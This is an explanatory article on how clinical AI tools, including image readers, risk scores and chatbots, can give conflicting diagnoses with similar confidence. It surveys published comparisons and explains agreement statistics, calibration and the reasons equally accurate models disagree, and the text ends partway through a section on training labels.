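# Clinical AI tools that give conflicting diagnoses with equal confidence: the risks to clinicians and how to show the disagreement

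## What does it mean for two diagnostic AI tools to disagree?

A clinical decision-support system is software that gives a clinician a diagnosis, a risk score or a recommendation about a particular patient. Hospitals have used simple versions for decades. Newer ones use patterns from large collections of past cases instead of rules written by a programmer, and they have spread furthest in radiology, the specialty that reads X-rays and scans. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine.

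Two diagnostic AI tools disagree when their conclusions about the same patient differ. This definition can be hard to apply because their outputs aren't always comparable. One tool may give a yes or no while the other gives a score, or one may check for a disease that the other has no label for. Even when both display a percentage, the percentages may measure different things.

### The tools and the form of their answers

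Image-reading tools mark what looks abnormal in an X-ray, scan or photograph. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) compared two commercial products that a university hospital in Ankara had connected to its image archive. Each product took the chest X-ray from the archive, without any clinical information about the patient, and sent back an image showing its findings, such as a fracture or fluid around the lung. The makers had trained the two products on different collections, one of more than 300,000 X-rays and the other of about 4 million.

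Risk scores and alerts sit inside the electronic patient record. The oldest follow explicit rules, such as warning a doctor who orders a drug that interacts badly with one the patient already takes. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Knowable Magazine that physicians override such warnings about half the time. They can do so with some confidence because they can check the rule against what they know. Newer risk models use laboratory values, vital signs and history to calculate a number, such as the chance that an inpatient will get worse. Many of these models, like the neural networks behind most image readers, provide no reasoning that a doctor could check.

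Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions in prose. A doctor can type in a whole case and get back a paragraph, or a list of possible diagnoses with the most likely first.

A diagnostic tool may give its answer as a yes/no flag, a score, a ranked list or a piece of text. Health Education England, formerly the training body for England's National Health Service, adds in its guidance that a tool may express its certainty as a number, a scale or a phrase ("high probability"). It also points out that the output can look more like a colleague's opinion than a test result. A doctor combines a blood count with other facts about the patient, but a risk score may already include some of those facts, such as age and history, and a doctor who does not know this can easily count them twice.

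Two tools' answers are awkward to compare when they take different forms. If an image-reading tool reports no suspicious finding and a language model ranks lung cancer third of five possible diagnoses, whether they disagree depends on how seriously the doctor takes a third-ranked diagnosis.

### Thresholds, error rates and confidence

A diagnostic tool that gives a yes/no flag usually calculates a score first, then reports the finding as present if the score is above a set threshold. If a tool scores a shadow on an X-ray at 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, the doctor sees a flag when the threshold is 0.60 but not when it is 0.65. A lower threshold catches more disease but also raises more false alarms.

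Two measures describe that trade-off. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom a tool flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. *Comparison of three commercial AI tools for detection and malignancy assessment* (Tokur, von Stackelberg and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial software on the CT scans of 374 patients in Heidelberg. Each patient had a lung nodule, a small spot that may be a cancer but is usually harmless; in this group 189 were malignant and 185 benign. One product, from Optellum, gives each nodule a malignancy score, and the researchers counted a score above 7 as high risk. At that threshold, it flagged 143 of the 189 cancers, a sensitivity of 76%, and cleared 164 of the 185 benign nodules, a specificity of 89%.

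A doctor looking at a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease. The Optellum product flagged 143 cancers and 21 benign nodules, so 87% of its flags were correct.

This last figure would be much lower in ordinary practice, because half of the Heidelberg patients had cancer, a far higher proportion than a doctor usually sees. Among 1,000 patients of whom 14 have cancer, a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag about 11 of the 14 cancers and about 112 of the 986 healthy patients. Roughly ten of every eleven flags would be false alarms, giving a positive predictive value of about 9%. That cancer rate is realistic. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Study Highlights Variability in AI Software for Lung Cancer Detection* (2026) reported a comparison of seven chest X-ray products on 5,235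 patients, 1.4% of whom had lung cancer.

A confidence score is the number or wording a tool displays to indicate how certain its answer is in a particular case. It often looks like a probability but isn't one. A tool may display "90%" because its internal score was 0.90, even if nobody has checked that nine in ten such patients have the disease. A tool is well calibrated if its scores match how often the disease is present, so that 80% of the patients given a score of 80% have it. Health Education England gives the example of a tool that states 80% certainty and is right 70% of the time, and describes poor calibration as common in deep neural networks. Even good calibration describes only a group. If 100 patients each get a well-calibrated 80%, about 20 of them do not have the disease, and the score does not show which.

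Nina Kottler, a radiologist and the chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, argued in Knowable Magazine that tools should report a confidence estimate with each answer, because no radiologist can know the quirks of several systems. This is sensible advice for a single tool, but when two tools contradict each other with equally high confidence, the estimates do not help the radiologist choose between them.

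### What the tools can disagree about

The simplest disagreement is about whether a finding is present. When two products were compared on the same X-rays in Ankara, both at their makers' default thresholds, one was more sensitive for nodules, fractures and fluid around the lung, and the other was more specific. The first therefore detected abnormalities that the second missed, but also raised false alarms that the second did not.

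Tools can also mark the same patch of lung but label it differently. One of the Ankara products had separate labels for pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lung, often from a failing heart) and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). The other had only "opacity" and "consolidation", so Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues had to merge all of these labels into one category before they could compare the two products. Some label conflicts are therefore only differences of vocabulary, because "atelectasis" and "opacity" can both correctly describe the same shadow. Others matter a great deal, such as when one label points to heart failure and the other to pneumonia, because the two conditions need different drugs. If a tool has no label for a condition, the absence of that condition from its output doesn't mean the tool has ruled it out.

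In a third kind of conflict, the tools agree on the finding but disagree on what to do about it or how soon. Tokur and colleagues also tested a Coreline Soft product on the same nodules as the Optellum score. It sorts nodules by Lung-RADS, which uses size and type to assign each nodule to a management category. At the study's cut-offs, the Coreline product put 273 of the 374 patients in the high-risk group and the Optellum product put 164 there, so the two must have disagreed on at least 109 patients.

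People can agree on a diagnosis and still disagree about treatment. *患者自带AI诊断进诊室，医生为何先叹气？* (吕, 林 and 陈, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a surgeon whose patient had stomach cancer. The family had looked up the operation with an AI tool and insisted that the surgeon remove at least 30 lymph nodes. Research links more thorough removal to prognosis, but the right number depends on the stage of the tumour and on how many nodes the surgeon can find.

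### A tool against a clinician

The dispute over the lymph nodes was between an AI tool and a surgeon, and researchers have studied such conflicts far more than conflicts between two tools. In the usual experiment, clinicians judge cases with the help of a single tool whose advice the researchers have deliberately made faulty. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes two of these experiments. In a trial of only 44 physicians in Lahore, those who had access to some flawed suggestions averaged 73.3% on a score of diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those whose suggestions were all accurate. In the United States, the accuracy of 457 clinicians fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw systematically biased predictions. Doctors who disagree with AI may also be more likely to lose a malpractice suit, according to research reported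 in the Axios article *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026).

These results do not apply directly to two tools. A clinician using a single tool that is wrong has only their own doubt to warn them. If two tools contradict each other, the clinician knows that at least one is wrong, but may have no opinion of their own to break the tie.

### How a clinician ends up with two answers

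Sometimes the hospital has bought, or is trying out, more than one product for the same job, as in Ankara. Such products are not interchangeable, though buyers might expect them to be. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models*, which covers the same seven-product comparison, reports that the devices frequently flagged different patients.

The two answers probably come more often from different kinds of tools. For example, an alert in the patient's record might flag a possible infection, but when the doctor describes the case to a chatbot, it puts a blood clot in the lung at the top of its list. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* gives some idea of how often this could happen. Of the 1,342 US physicians who answered the question, 72% used at least one AI application in their practice, and the average number of uses was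 2.3. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes physicians who were unsure what their practice had. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care (39%), and 17% used AI to help with diagnosis. Nobody appears to have counted how often two of a doctor's tools assess the same patient.

The second answer may also come from a chatbot the patient has consulted. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a survey from June 2026, found that a quarter of US adults use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 22% use them to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis. Most people who had asked AI about their physical health followed up with a professional, though about 42% did not, according to a poll by the health-policy organisation KFF cited in Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*.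 In China, 69.7% of 1,333 people polled take the AI's advice to their doctor, according to *先问AI再看医生* (2026), an article in the business newspaper 经济观察报. American patients seem less likely to tell their doctors. In the AMA survey, 29% of physicians said that no patient had ever disclosed using AI, while 30% believed that most of their patients probably used it. Some doctors must therefore be contradicting a chatbot without knowing it.

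A patient's chatbot has usually worked from different information than the clinic's tools. 吕 and colleagues describe a patient with a sprained back. The chatbot DeepSeek had diagnosed an acute muscle injury, and the patient had concluded that the right treatment was to lie flat and rest. A physical examination, which no chatbot could perform, pointed to a joint problem in the legs, and treating that helped. An Oxford experiment with about 1,300 lay participants, which 经济观察报 also describes, shows how much information can be lost when people describe a case to a chatbot. Language models given the written cases directly named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. When participants described the same cases to the same models in their own words, the figure fell below 34.5%. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but they too depend on what the patient thinks to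 mention.

A patient's chatbot creates a disagreement between tools only if the clinic has its own tool working on the same question. Otherwise, the disagreement is between the chatbot and the doctor. Doctors seem fairly calm about that. In a Fudan University survey of only 75 doctors, 48% said they would discuss the AI's answer further with the patient, and two doctors (2.67%) said they would reject it outright.

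### An invented example: one chest X-ray, two tools

In an invented case, two tools read the same chest X-ray from a 62-year-old smoker with a cough. Tool A reports a suspicious nodule and Tool B reports no suspicious finding, yet both display "90% confident".

The tools disagree about whether a finding is present, which is the simplest kind of conflict. The two 90% figures are harder to interpret. Tool A's might be the probability that the marked spot is a nodule, the probability that it is cancer, or a raw, uncalibrated score. Tool B's might refer to the whole image and every abnormality on its list. The doctor can compare the figures directly only if both are probabilities about the same finding. In that case, A's figure means a 90% chance of a suspicious nodule, and B's means a 10% chance.

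Neither answer settles whether the patient is ill. Most nodules are benign, so A may be right about the nodule in a patient who has no cancer. B may be right about the X-ray and still miss a nodule in the lung. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues confirmed 783 nodules on CT, and radiologists judged 588 of them invisible on the matching X-ray, most because they were very small. Following A leads to a CT scan that may be needless, while following B means sending the patient home and leaving any cancer to grow.

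## How often do AI tools disagree about the same patient?

How often AI tools disagree depends heavily on the task. Two programs that select stroke patients for surgery gave different answers for about one patient in eight. In a comparison of lung-cancer software, two of the products must have disagreed about nearly two patients in five.

Most researchers who run several tools on the same patients publish each tool's accuracy but don't count how often the tools disagree. The difference between the numbers of patients two tools flag still gives a minimum. If one tool flags 100 patients and another flags 60, they disagree about at least 40, and about more if some of the 60 are not among the 100. These counts include disagreements at any confidence level, so they don't show how often two tools disagree when both display high confidence.

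### Seven products on the same chest X-rays

The lung-cancer comparison is the study of seven chest X-ray products mentioned earlier, which Ahmed Maiter and colleagues at Sheffield Teaching Hospitals published in *Radiology* in May 2026. The hospital had taken the X-rays for various reasons, and 72 of the 5,235 patients had a confirmed lung cancer that was visible on the image. All seven products carry the CE mark, which allows their sale in Europe, but only one is cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, according to *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026).

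The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported in *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* (2026) that the products' sensitivity ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%. The least sensitive product flagged 15 of the 72 cancers and the most sensitive flagged 56, so the two disagreed about at least 41 of the people who had cancer.

The products also differed widely on patients without a visible cancer. Specificity ranged from 58.9% to 98.4%, which means roughly 2,120 false alarms for one product and 80 for another. Those two products must have disagreed about at least 2,040 or so patients, 39% of everyone in the study. The share of flagged patients who had a visible cancer ranged from 1.5% to 28.4%, depending on the product.

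Maiter and colleagues also compared the products with the reports radiologists wrote at the time. Three products detected more of the cancers than the radiologists had, and four detected fewer. Each of the seven raised between 10 and 2,039 more false alarms than the radiologists did.

One X-ray of an 86-year-old woman showed a Golden S sign, a curved edge that can appear when a tumour blocks an airway and part of the lung collapses around it. The sign strongly suggests cancer. Three of the seven products found nothing on the image. Another outlined the right area but labelled it as a collapsed segment of lung, and nothing else in its output would have made a doctor suspect cancer. Maiter and colleagues chose this image as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the products disagree this much about an obvious case.

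The study used images from only one hospital and one X-ray system. The makers use different labels, so the researchers had to decide which outputs counted as a suspected tumour, and other decisions might have changed the level of agreement. They also did not compare the spots that the products marked, so two products that flagged the same patient because of different shadows would count as agreeing.

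In an editorial on the study, Cornelia Schaefer-Prokop and Steven Schalekamp of Radboud University Medical Centre argued that researchers need to find out how and why the tools differ, as well as measure the variation. They wrote that the profession also needs a common framework for testing products against each other.

### What kappa measures

Maiter and colleagues summarised the agreement among all seven products as a kappa of 0.24, which AuntMinnie describes as minimal. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. The correction matters because two tools that each clear nearly everyone will agree about most patients even if they pick the few they flag at random. The formula is:

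kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In *Comparative validation of automated perfusion analysis software for ischemic penumbra estimation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) ran two stroke programs, RAPID and JLK PWI, on the brain scans of 163 patients. The programs assessed whether each patient qualified for thrombectomy, an operation that removes a clot from an artery in the brain. The table shows their result beside an invented example in which two tools look for a rare disease in 1,000 people.

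| | Both yes | Only one yes | Both no | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 163 patients | 58 | 19 | 86 | 88% | 51% | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Invented rare disease, 1,000 patients | 10 | 40 | 950 | 96% | 94% | 0.31 | 0.96 |

In the stroke study, RAPID classed 38% of the patients as eligible and JLK PWI classed 45% as eligible. If their results were unrelated, both programs would have classed 17% of patients as eligible and 34% as ineligible, agreeing on 51% by chance. They actually agreed on 88%, which is 37 of the 49 percentage points available above chance, or 0.76.

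In the invented case, each tool flags 30 of the 1,000 people, but only 10 people appear in both groups. The tools agree about 960 people, but two tools that each flagged 30 people at random would agree about 942, so kappa is only 0.31. Despite the 96% agreement, when one tool flags a patient, the other flags the same patient only a third of the time.

When a disease is rare, as lung cancer was in Sheffield, two products can therefore have a low kappa even if most of their results match. But rarity does not seem to explain the Sheffield result. Hall quotes the researchers as finding similar patterns among the 72 patients with visible cancer, where the disease was not rare. They concluded that the products themselves differed. The raw disagreement was also large, at least between the products with the highest and lowest specificity.

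The last column shows Gwet's AC1, which uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. AC1 stays high when nearly all the answers are no. For the same answers, the invented tools have a kappa of 0.31 and an AC1 of 0.96. Some studies that report better agreement between AI tools use AC1, so their figures cannot be compared directly with Sheffield's 0.24.

### Other comparisons of chest X-rays and CT scans

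A study at a Swiss university hospital found closer agreement between two commercial chest X-ray products, Rayvolve and ChestView. *Novel Artificial Intelligence Chest X-ray Diagnostics* (Bosbach, Schoeni and colleagues, 2026) compared them on 279 images for seven kinds of abnormality. It describes their agreement as substantial for consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), based on a balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.84. This measure treats one product's answers as the truth and averages the share of its positives and the share of its negatives that the other product matched. The products therefore still differed fairly often, even on these two findings.

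The better result may be due more to the findings than to the products, since ChestView was also one of the seven tested in Sheffield. Consolidation and effusion are more common than nodules and masses in the middle of the chest. For nodules and for these masses, each product in the Swiss study matched the radiologists much less well, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.31 compared with 0.70 to 0.73 for effusion. Tools that each match the radiologists poorly can also often disagree with each other.

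In a 2024 study covered by Diagnostic Imaging, seven AI products for finding nodules read the X-rays of 386 patients, 144 of whom had at least one nodule. The highest sensitivity was 89% and the next highest was 75%, so those two products must have disagreed on at least about one in seven positive cases.

AI tools can disagree even on CT scans, which show lung nodules much more clearly than X-rays do. *Lung nodule detection and potential impact on guideline-based management* (Jöbstl, Luger and colleagues, 2026) compared three commercial products on CT scans from 740 patients in Innsbruck. Siemens's AI-Rad Companion found 375 nodules that were not clearly benign and needed follow-up, MeVis's Veolity found 373 and contextflow's product found 341, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the products disagreed on 102 such nodules, each found by at least one product and missed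 by at least one other. Depending on the product, 41% to 57% of the missed nodules had a calculated cancer risk of 10% or more.

The Innsbruck products also differed in how often they made obvious mistakes. Nearly half of Veolity's 1,536 marks were plainly wrong, often because it had marked something like a blood vessel, compared with 23% of AI-Rad Companion's. A radiologist can dismiss a vessel quickly, so these conflicts probably waste time more often than they mislead anyone.

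Small differences in measurement also affected the recommended follow-up. The British Thoracic Society's guidelines set the next step partly by size, using narrow bands. Under them, contextflow's measurements led to a one-year follow-up scan for 44 nodules, and Veolity's for 18. The differences in management were not statistically significant under the Fleischner Society's guidelines, which Jöbstl and colleagues consider more robust. They may be right, but those guidelines exclude patients with cancer, so they applied to only about a quarter of the nodules, and a smaller sample makes a difference harder to detect.

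In Heidelberg, by contrast, Tokur and colleagues found that the Siemens and Coreline products agreed closely on basic descriptions of nodules. For the one nodule selected in each patient, the products almost always identified the same lobe (kappa 0.95) and measured a similar size. They agreed only moderately on whether the nodule was solid (kappa 0.44), probably because of the rarity effect again, since 96% of the nodules were solid. Their more serious disagreement, described earlier, was over which patients were at high risk of cancer.

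### Stroke software

The programs that Kim and colleagues compared measure how much of the brain has died and how much is short of blood but might be saved. A doctor may use these volumes to decide, often within minutes, whether to operate. Of the 19 patients on whom the programs disagreed, 15 qualified for the operation only according to JLK PWI and 4 only according to RAPID. In 13 of those 15 cases, RAPID had measured more than 70 millilitres of dead tissue, the upper limit in the trial criteria the researchers used.

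The programs disagreed on only 6 of 123 patients under another trial's criteria, which rely less on measuring blood flow. Kim and colleagues, several of whom work for the company that makes JLK PWI, present these results as support for it. The agreement is much better than among the Sheffield products. However, the study compared the programs only with each other, not with what later happened to the brain, so it can't show which program was right about the 19 patients. The trials' limits may also suit some software better than others. *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, notes that those limits were based on RAPID and warns that other programs may select different patients.

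*Assessing the accuracy of automated CT perfusion software in excluding acute stroke* (Thormann, Faltass and colleagues, 2025), a German study, ran two programs on the original CT scans of 58 patients whom doctors had suspected of having a stroke but whose later MRI scans showed none. Cercare's program reported no dead tissue in 57 of the 58. At two of the three settings tested, Siemens's syngo.via reported dead tissue in every patient whose scan it could process, with median volumes of about 92 and 38 millilitres. At the third setting, it did so in most patients.

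Cercare's program scored better, but a program that always reported zero would have scored better still, because none of the patients had a stroke on MRI. The study therefore cannot show whether Cercare's program detects real strokes. It does show that two programs sold for the same job can disagree about almost every patient in a group, and an emergency doctor cannot know beforehand that a patient belongs to that group.

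### Eye screening

Diabetes can damage the retina, and screening programmes photograph patients' eyes to catch the damage before it causes blindness. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) tested eight commercial systems on images from 202,886 screening visits in London. The systems' sensitivity for disease that needed referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%.

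The systems differed far more over patients in whom human graders saw no diabetic damage. One system raised a false alarm for 4.3% of them and another for 61.4%, so those two must have disagreed about at least 57 of every 100. Some of these disagreements were not about diagnosis, because the researchers also counted an image as positive if a system could not assess it. The patient would need a human grader whether the system detected damage or could not assess the image.

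The systems agreed much more on the most advanced form of the disease, in which fragile new blood vessels grow in the eye. All eight London systems caught at least 95.8% of those cases. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) describes four commercial systems that did even better on 689 people in Tanzania. Three identified all 93 advanced cases, and the fourth missed one. The four systems' specificity ranged only from 70.3% to 79.0%, so the wide spread on healthy eyes in London is not inevitable.

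Sometimes one tool gives a diagnosis and the other gives no answer. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) compared IDx-DR and RetCAD on 1,716 patients at a German diabetes centre, whose pupils had not been widened with drops. IDx-DR returned no result for 438 patients (25.5%) because of poor image quality. RetCAD gave a score for every patient with an image, but for 120 patients it also flagged at least one eye's image as too poor to use.

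When the two systems gave a result, IDx-DR detected 90% of patients with more than mild disease and RetCAD detected 70%. The comparison is a little unfair to RetCAD, because the researchers scored it on many poor images that IDx-DR had rejected. If patients without a result count as missed, RetCAD does better, detecting 60% to IDx-DR's 53%. A doctor with both systems would often see a confident-looking score from one and no result from the other, and giving no result might be more sensible when the photograph is blurred.

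### Scores for patients who are getting worse

Hospitals use early warning scores to spot inpatients who may soon need intensive care. In the largest comparison, *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) calculated six scores for 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven Health System. They matched the thresholds so that each score had about the same specificity at any given moment. Newer versions of the scores may behave differently.

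Even with matched thresholds, the number of alerts varied a lot. The Modified Early Warning Score, which uses simple addition and no AI, reached its high-risk threshold during 60,547 stays, and the Rothman Index, a proprietary AI score, during 29,036. The two therefore disagreed about at least 31,511 stays, or 9% of all stays. The proportion was higher among the 16,693 patients who went on to die on a ward or move to intensive care. A newer AI score, eCART, raised an alert for 12,711 of them and the Rothman Index for 7,927, so these two scores disagreed about at least 29% of those patients.

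Warning scores can also disagree about timing. The median high-risk warning came 11 hours before the patient deteriorated with eCART and one hour before with the Epic Deterioration Index. Even if both scores eventually rate a patient as high-risk, a nurse who checks them between the two warnings could see a high-risk rating on only one. AgileMD, which sells eCART, employed at least one of the researchers, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking.

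Later work still concentrates on accuracy. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (2025) reports that eCART detected 51.8% of deteriorations at its moderate-risk threshold, while the Modified Early Warning Score detected 38.9%. The gap implies many conflicts, but the comparison does not show how often the two scores disagreed about the same patient.

### Chatbots given the same case

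*Large Language Models in Neurological Practice* (2025), which compared ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini on the same neurology patients, comes closest to a direct count of conflicts between chatbots. One chatbot was right and the other wrong in 29% of cases (only ChatGPT was wrong in 11%, and only Gemini in 18%). Both were wrong in another 36%, where they may or may not have given the same wrong diagnosis. ChatGPT-3.5 was already old by then, and current models would probably do better.

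Reported agreement was higher in *Human expertise or artificial intelligence?* (Brand, Mokhtari and colleagues, 2026), which tested four free chatbots and 17 dermatologists on 20 photographs of diseased nails. The chatbots' agreement on the first diagnosis came to an AC1 of 0.63, compared with 0.51 among the dermatologists. This measures whether the chatbots were right or wrong on the same images, not whether they named the same disease, so two chatbots counted as agreeing if one called a tumour a fungal infection and the other called it psoriasis.

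The chatbots' first diagnosis was correct for only 25% of the images, compared with 71% for the dermatologists. At that level of accuracy, an AC1 of 0.63 means that an average pair of chatbots was both right or both wrong on about 77% of the images, and much of this agreement came from both being wrong. With only 20 images, the true AC1 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.92. Several chatbots suggested antifungal treatment for melanoma under the nail or for other tumours, so a second opinion from another chatbot would not always have helped.

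Newer models still differ on real patients. *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic* (2026) gave three chatbots clinical data and chest X-rays from 120 patients. ChatGPT-5.2 matched the reference diagnosis for 78 patients, Microsoft Copilot for 76 and Gemini 3 Flash for 58, so ChatGPT and Gemini must have given different diagnoses for at least 20 patients. ChatGPT and Copilot could also have been right about quite different patients, despite their similar totals.

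High accuracy limits how often two tools can disagree, because they give the same answer whenever both are right. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in the Diagnosis, Urgency Triage* used 40 written cases of eye emergencies, of which Claude Opus 4.1 diagnosed 35 correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 32. They made 5 and 8 errors, so they disagreed on at least 3 cases and at most 13. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark* (2026) tested newer models on blistering diseases of the mouth. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the key diagnostic features in 92% of cases and Gemini Pro 3 in 86%, so one succeeded where the other failed in at least 6% of cases and at most 22%.

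Chatbots probably agree more often on written test cases than they do in practice, because every model in a test receives the same tidy description. A doctor and a patient who consult different chatbots will usually describe the case differently.

### Harm to patients

Comparisons like these show that tools conflict, but not whether the conflicts have delayed or misdirected anyone's care. In most of them, researchers ran the software on stored images or records after doctors had made their decisions, and even the extra follow-up scans in Innsbruck were hypothetical.

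Incident reports about harm to patients may not record that two AI tools disagreed. Suppose one tool flags a lung cancer, but the doctor relies on another that misses it. The report will probably describe a missed cancer, and it will mention the tool that flagged it only if the writer knew about that result. Investigators can check this later only if the hospital kept both outputs. Chatbot advice is even harder to trace, because the conversation may exist only on the doctor's or the patient's phone.

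## Why do tools of similar accuracy reach opposite answers and both sound sure?

Accuracy is an average over many patients, so two tools can be equally accurate and still be wrong about different people. When equally accurate models give different predictions for the same person, researchers call it predictive multiplicity, a term that dates from 2020 according to *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026). In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman described a broader pattern, which he named the Rashomon effect, in which many models fit the same data about equally well.

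Overconfidence is part of the reason why both tools sound sure. But even two perfectly calibrated tools can contradict each other.

### How much two accurate tools can disagree

Suppose that two yes/no tools each diagnose 90 of 100 patients correctly, and that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. Tool A misdiagnoses 10 patients, and tool B also misdiagnoses one of those 10. That leaves 9 patients whom only A misdiagnoses and, by the same reasoning, 9 whom only B misdiagnoses. The tools therefore disagree on 18% of patients (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

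When two tools answer a yes/no question, they agree about any patient both get wrong, because there is only one wrong answer. If each tool is wrong about 10 of 100 patients, they disagree about 20 patients when their errors never overlap and about none when they are wrong about the same 10. A hospital that knows only that both tools are 90% accurate can therefore expect them to disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of patients.

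### An experiment with 1,500 models

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured how much disagreement can arise from chance alone. They trained 1,500 neural networks to classify five kinds of medical image: abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. For the main experiment, they trained 50 copies of each of four network designs on each task. The 50 copies had the same training images, labels and settings, and differed only in the random numbers their last layer started with.

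That was enough to change some of the answers. With the most stable design, which classified blood cells, the 50 copies disagreed on 1.2% of the images. With the least stable, which classified breast ultrasounds, they disagreed on 50%.

The 50% figure overstates how often a doctor with two tools would see them disagree, because it counts an image as unstable if even one of the 50 copies differs from the rest. Two copies picked at random from that group disagreed on only 10.6% of the images. Their average accuracy was 88.5%, so they would have disagreed on about 20% if their errors were independent. The copies must have shared about half of their errors, presumably because some images are hard for any network of that design.

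Lockfisch and colleagues cite a theoretical result that fits these numbers. Under certain conditions, separately trained copies of a model disagree about as often as they are wrong, so more accurate models should disagree less. When the researchers switched to a larger network, accuracy on retinal scans rose from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of scans on which all 50 copies agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. On chest X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate and overall agreement barely changed. But about 5% of the X-rays switched between stable and unstable, so the larger network would have changed which patients got an answer that depended on chance.

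Some of these "equally valid" models may have been better than others, which could explain part of their disagreement. The researchers counted models as equally good if a statistical test found no significant difference in their accuracy, but the breast ultrasound task had only 156 test images. Accuracy on that task varied by up to 16 percentage points among copies of one design. A second test, which compared the models image by image, found more differences. For one design on abdominal CT, only 12% of the other copies were statistically indistinguishable from the best one.

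The researchers also combined copies into ensembles of two, five or ten, which gave an answer only if every member agreed. This usually raised measured agreement. With one design on abdominal CT, it rose from 95.9% between two single models to 97.5% between two ensembles of ten. The ensembles were also more accurate on the images they classified, but they left others without an answer. On breast ultrasound, measured agreement fell for two of the four designs. Every member misclassified some chest X-rays in the same way, so the ensemble gave a unanimous wrong answer.

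Commercial products differ in far more than their random starting values, so chance in training can explain only part of conflicts as large as those Maiter and colleagues found in Sheffield.

### Different methods and thresholds

Developers also choose different statistical methods. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) used five methods to estimate the risk of a blood clot in a deep vein of the leg. All five models used the same six facts about the same 6,087 patients, of whom 1,146 had a clot.

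Three of the models ranked patients equally well, each with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.84. Given one patient with a clot and one without, each model assigned the higher risk to the patient with the clot 84% of the time. Two of the models used versions of logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and the third was a small neural network.

A missed clot can kill, so the researchers counted any predicted risk above 2% as positive. At that threshold, one of the regression models flagged every patient. The other flagged about 4,530, based on its sensitivity and specificity, while the neural network flagged about 2,180. Those two must have disagreed about roughly 2,350 patients, or 39% of the total. The AUC doesn't reflect this disagreement because it depends only on how each model ranks patients by risk, whereas a threshold depends on the risk estimates themselves.

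A small difference in estimated risk can put two tools on opposite sides of a threshold. One patient's estimated risk was 1.1% with one regression model, 1.2% with the neural network and 2.8% with the other regression model. For another patient, the estimates ranged from 3% to 37% across the five methods, yet every model flagged that patient.

The neural network was poorly calibrated at the low end of its scale, where the decision is made. About 5% of the patients to whom it gave a risk below 2% had a clot, although Yusufujiang and colleagues describe it as well calibrated. Some of the conflict between the tools therefore came from this poor calibration.

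Companies that sell these tools also choose their own thresholds. A company that worries most about missed cancers will set a lower threshold than one that worries most about false alarms, so their products can disagree about an X-ray even if they score it almost the same.

### Different patients, labels and information

A model developed in a specialist hospital may have learned from sicker patients than one developed in a screening programme. Developers may also define the disease differently. *Characterization of Risk Prediction Models for Acute Kidney Injury*, a review of 150 studies, found wide variation in the patients, in the information the models used and in what counted as kidney injury. If one tool predicts whether a blood test will rise mildly within two days and another predicts whether the patient will need dialysis within a week, their answers can appear to conflict even when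 both are right.

Training also requires labels that mark which patients have the disease. In an editorial, Cabitza (2026) describes the assumption that correct and objective labels exist as perhaps the most fundamental flaw in medical machine learning. Experts often disagree about the right label. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites research in which pathologists reached 75.3% concordance on breast biopsies, but only 48% on borderline cases. Two tools trained on labels from different pathologists could reproduce the pathologists' disagreement.

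Developers must also decide how to treat uncertain labels. The chest X-ray collection that Lockfisch and colleagues used marks some findings as uncertain. The team counted an uncertain finding as present if it was collapsed lung tissue, fluid in the lung or fluid around it, and as absent otherwise. Another developer could reasonably do the opposite, and their tool would probably flag different borderline patients.

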